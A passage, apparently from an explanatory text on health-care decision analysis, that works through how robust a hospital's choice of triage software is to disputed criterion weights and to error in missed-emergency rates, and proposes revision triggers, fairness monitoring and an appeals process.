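To beat B, A needs a w₁ above 0.52 if w₂ is 0.20, and above 0.61 if w₂ is 0.35. A beats B in 42.5 per cent of the combinations, so the weights can't settle the choice between them. That figure is not the probability that A is the better tool, because some combinations are more plausible than others. If A and B were the only bids, the board would have to choose on other grounds and say so.

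The corresponding differences for C are

C − A = 10 − 20w₁ + 25w₂

C − B = 30w₁ − 5w₂ − 10

Within the same ranges, C scores at least 2 points higher than A and at least 1.75 points higher than B, so the hospital can choose C without resolving the disagreement over weights.

The choice is much less robust to errors in the performance data. Each extra missed emergency per 1,000 patients lowers C's score by 6 points with the first panel's weights and 5 with the second's. C leads the runner-up by 4.25 points with the first set and 3.5 with the second, so with either set it falls behind if it misses more than about 5.7 emergencies per 1,000 patients instead of 5. If the vendor's trial found 25 missed emergencies among 5,000 patients, the true rate could be between about 3 and 7 per 1,000, so the hospital would learn more from a larger trial than from another survey of values.

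### When should the hospital decide again?

The rate of 5.7 can also serve as a trigger for revision. If C's measured rate rises above it, the hospital should compare the tools again. A month's data would be too noisy for this check. With 4,000 patients a month and a true rate of 5, chance alone would push the measured rate above 5.7 in more than a quarter of months. Over a year, with 48,000 patients, this would happen only about 2 per cent of the time.

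Other triggers should include a major software update, a change in the hospital's patients, and staff starting to ignore alarms. The hospital should also track results by language, age and ethnicity, because a fair procedure can have unintended effects. *Hammer or Measuring Tape*, an article on justice in health care, recommends combining procedures for choosing criteria that are just with tools that measure their effects in practice. Even if nothing goes wrong, the hospital should repeat the survey every few years, since people's values may change as they get used to the software.

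Patients and staff should be able to appeal against the weights as well as against individual triage decisions. Someone who did not sit on the committee should hear these appeals and have the power to suspend the software, which would meet the enforcement condition of accountability for reasonableness. The purchase contract has to allow for this, because a successful appeal may change nothing if the vendor controls the alarm threshold and the hospital can't leave the contract for five years.
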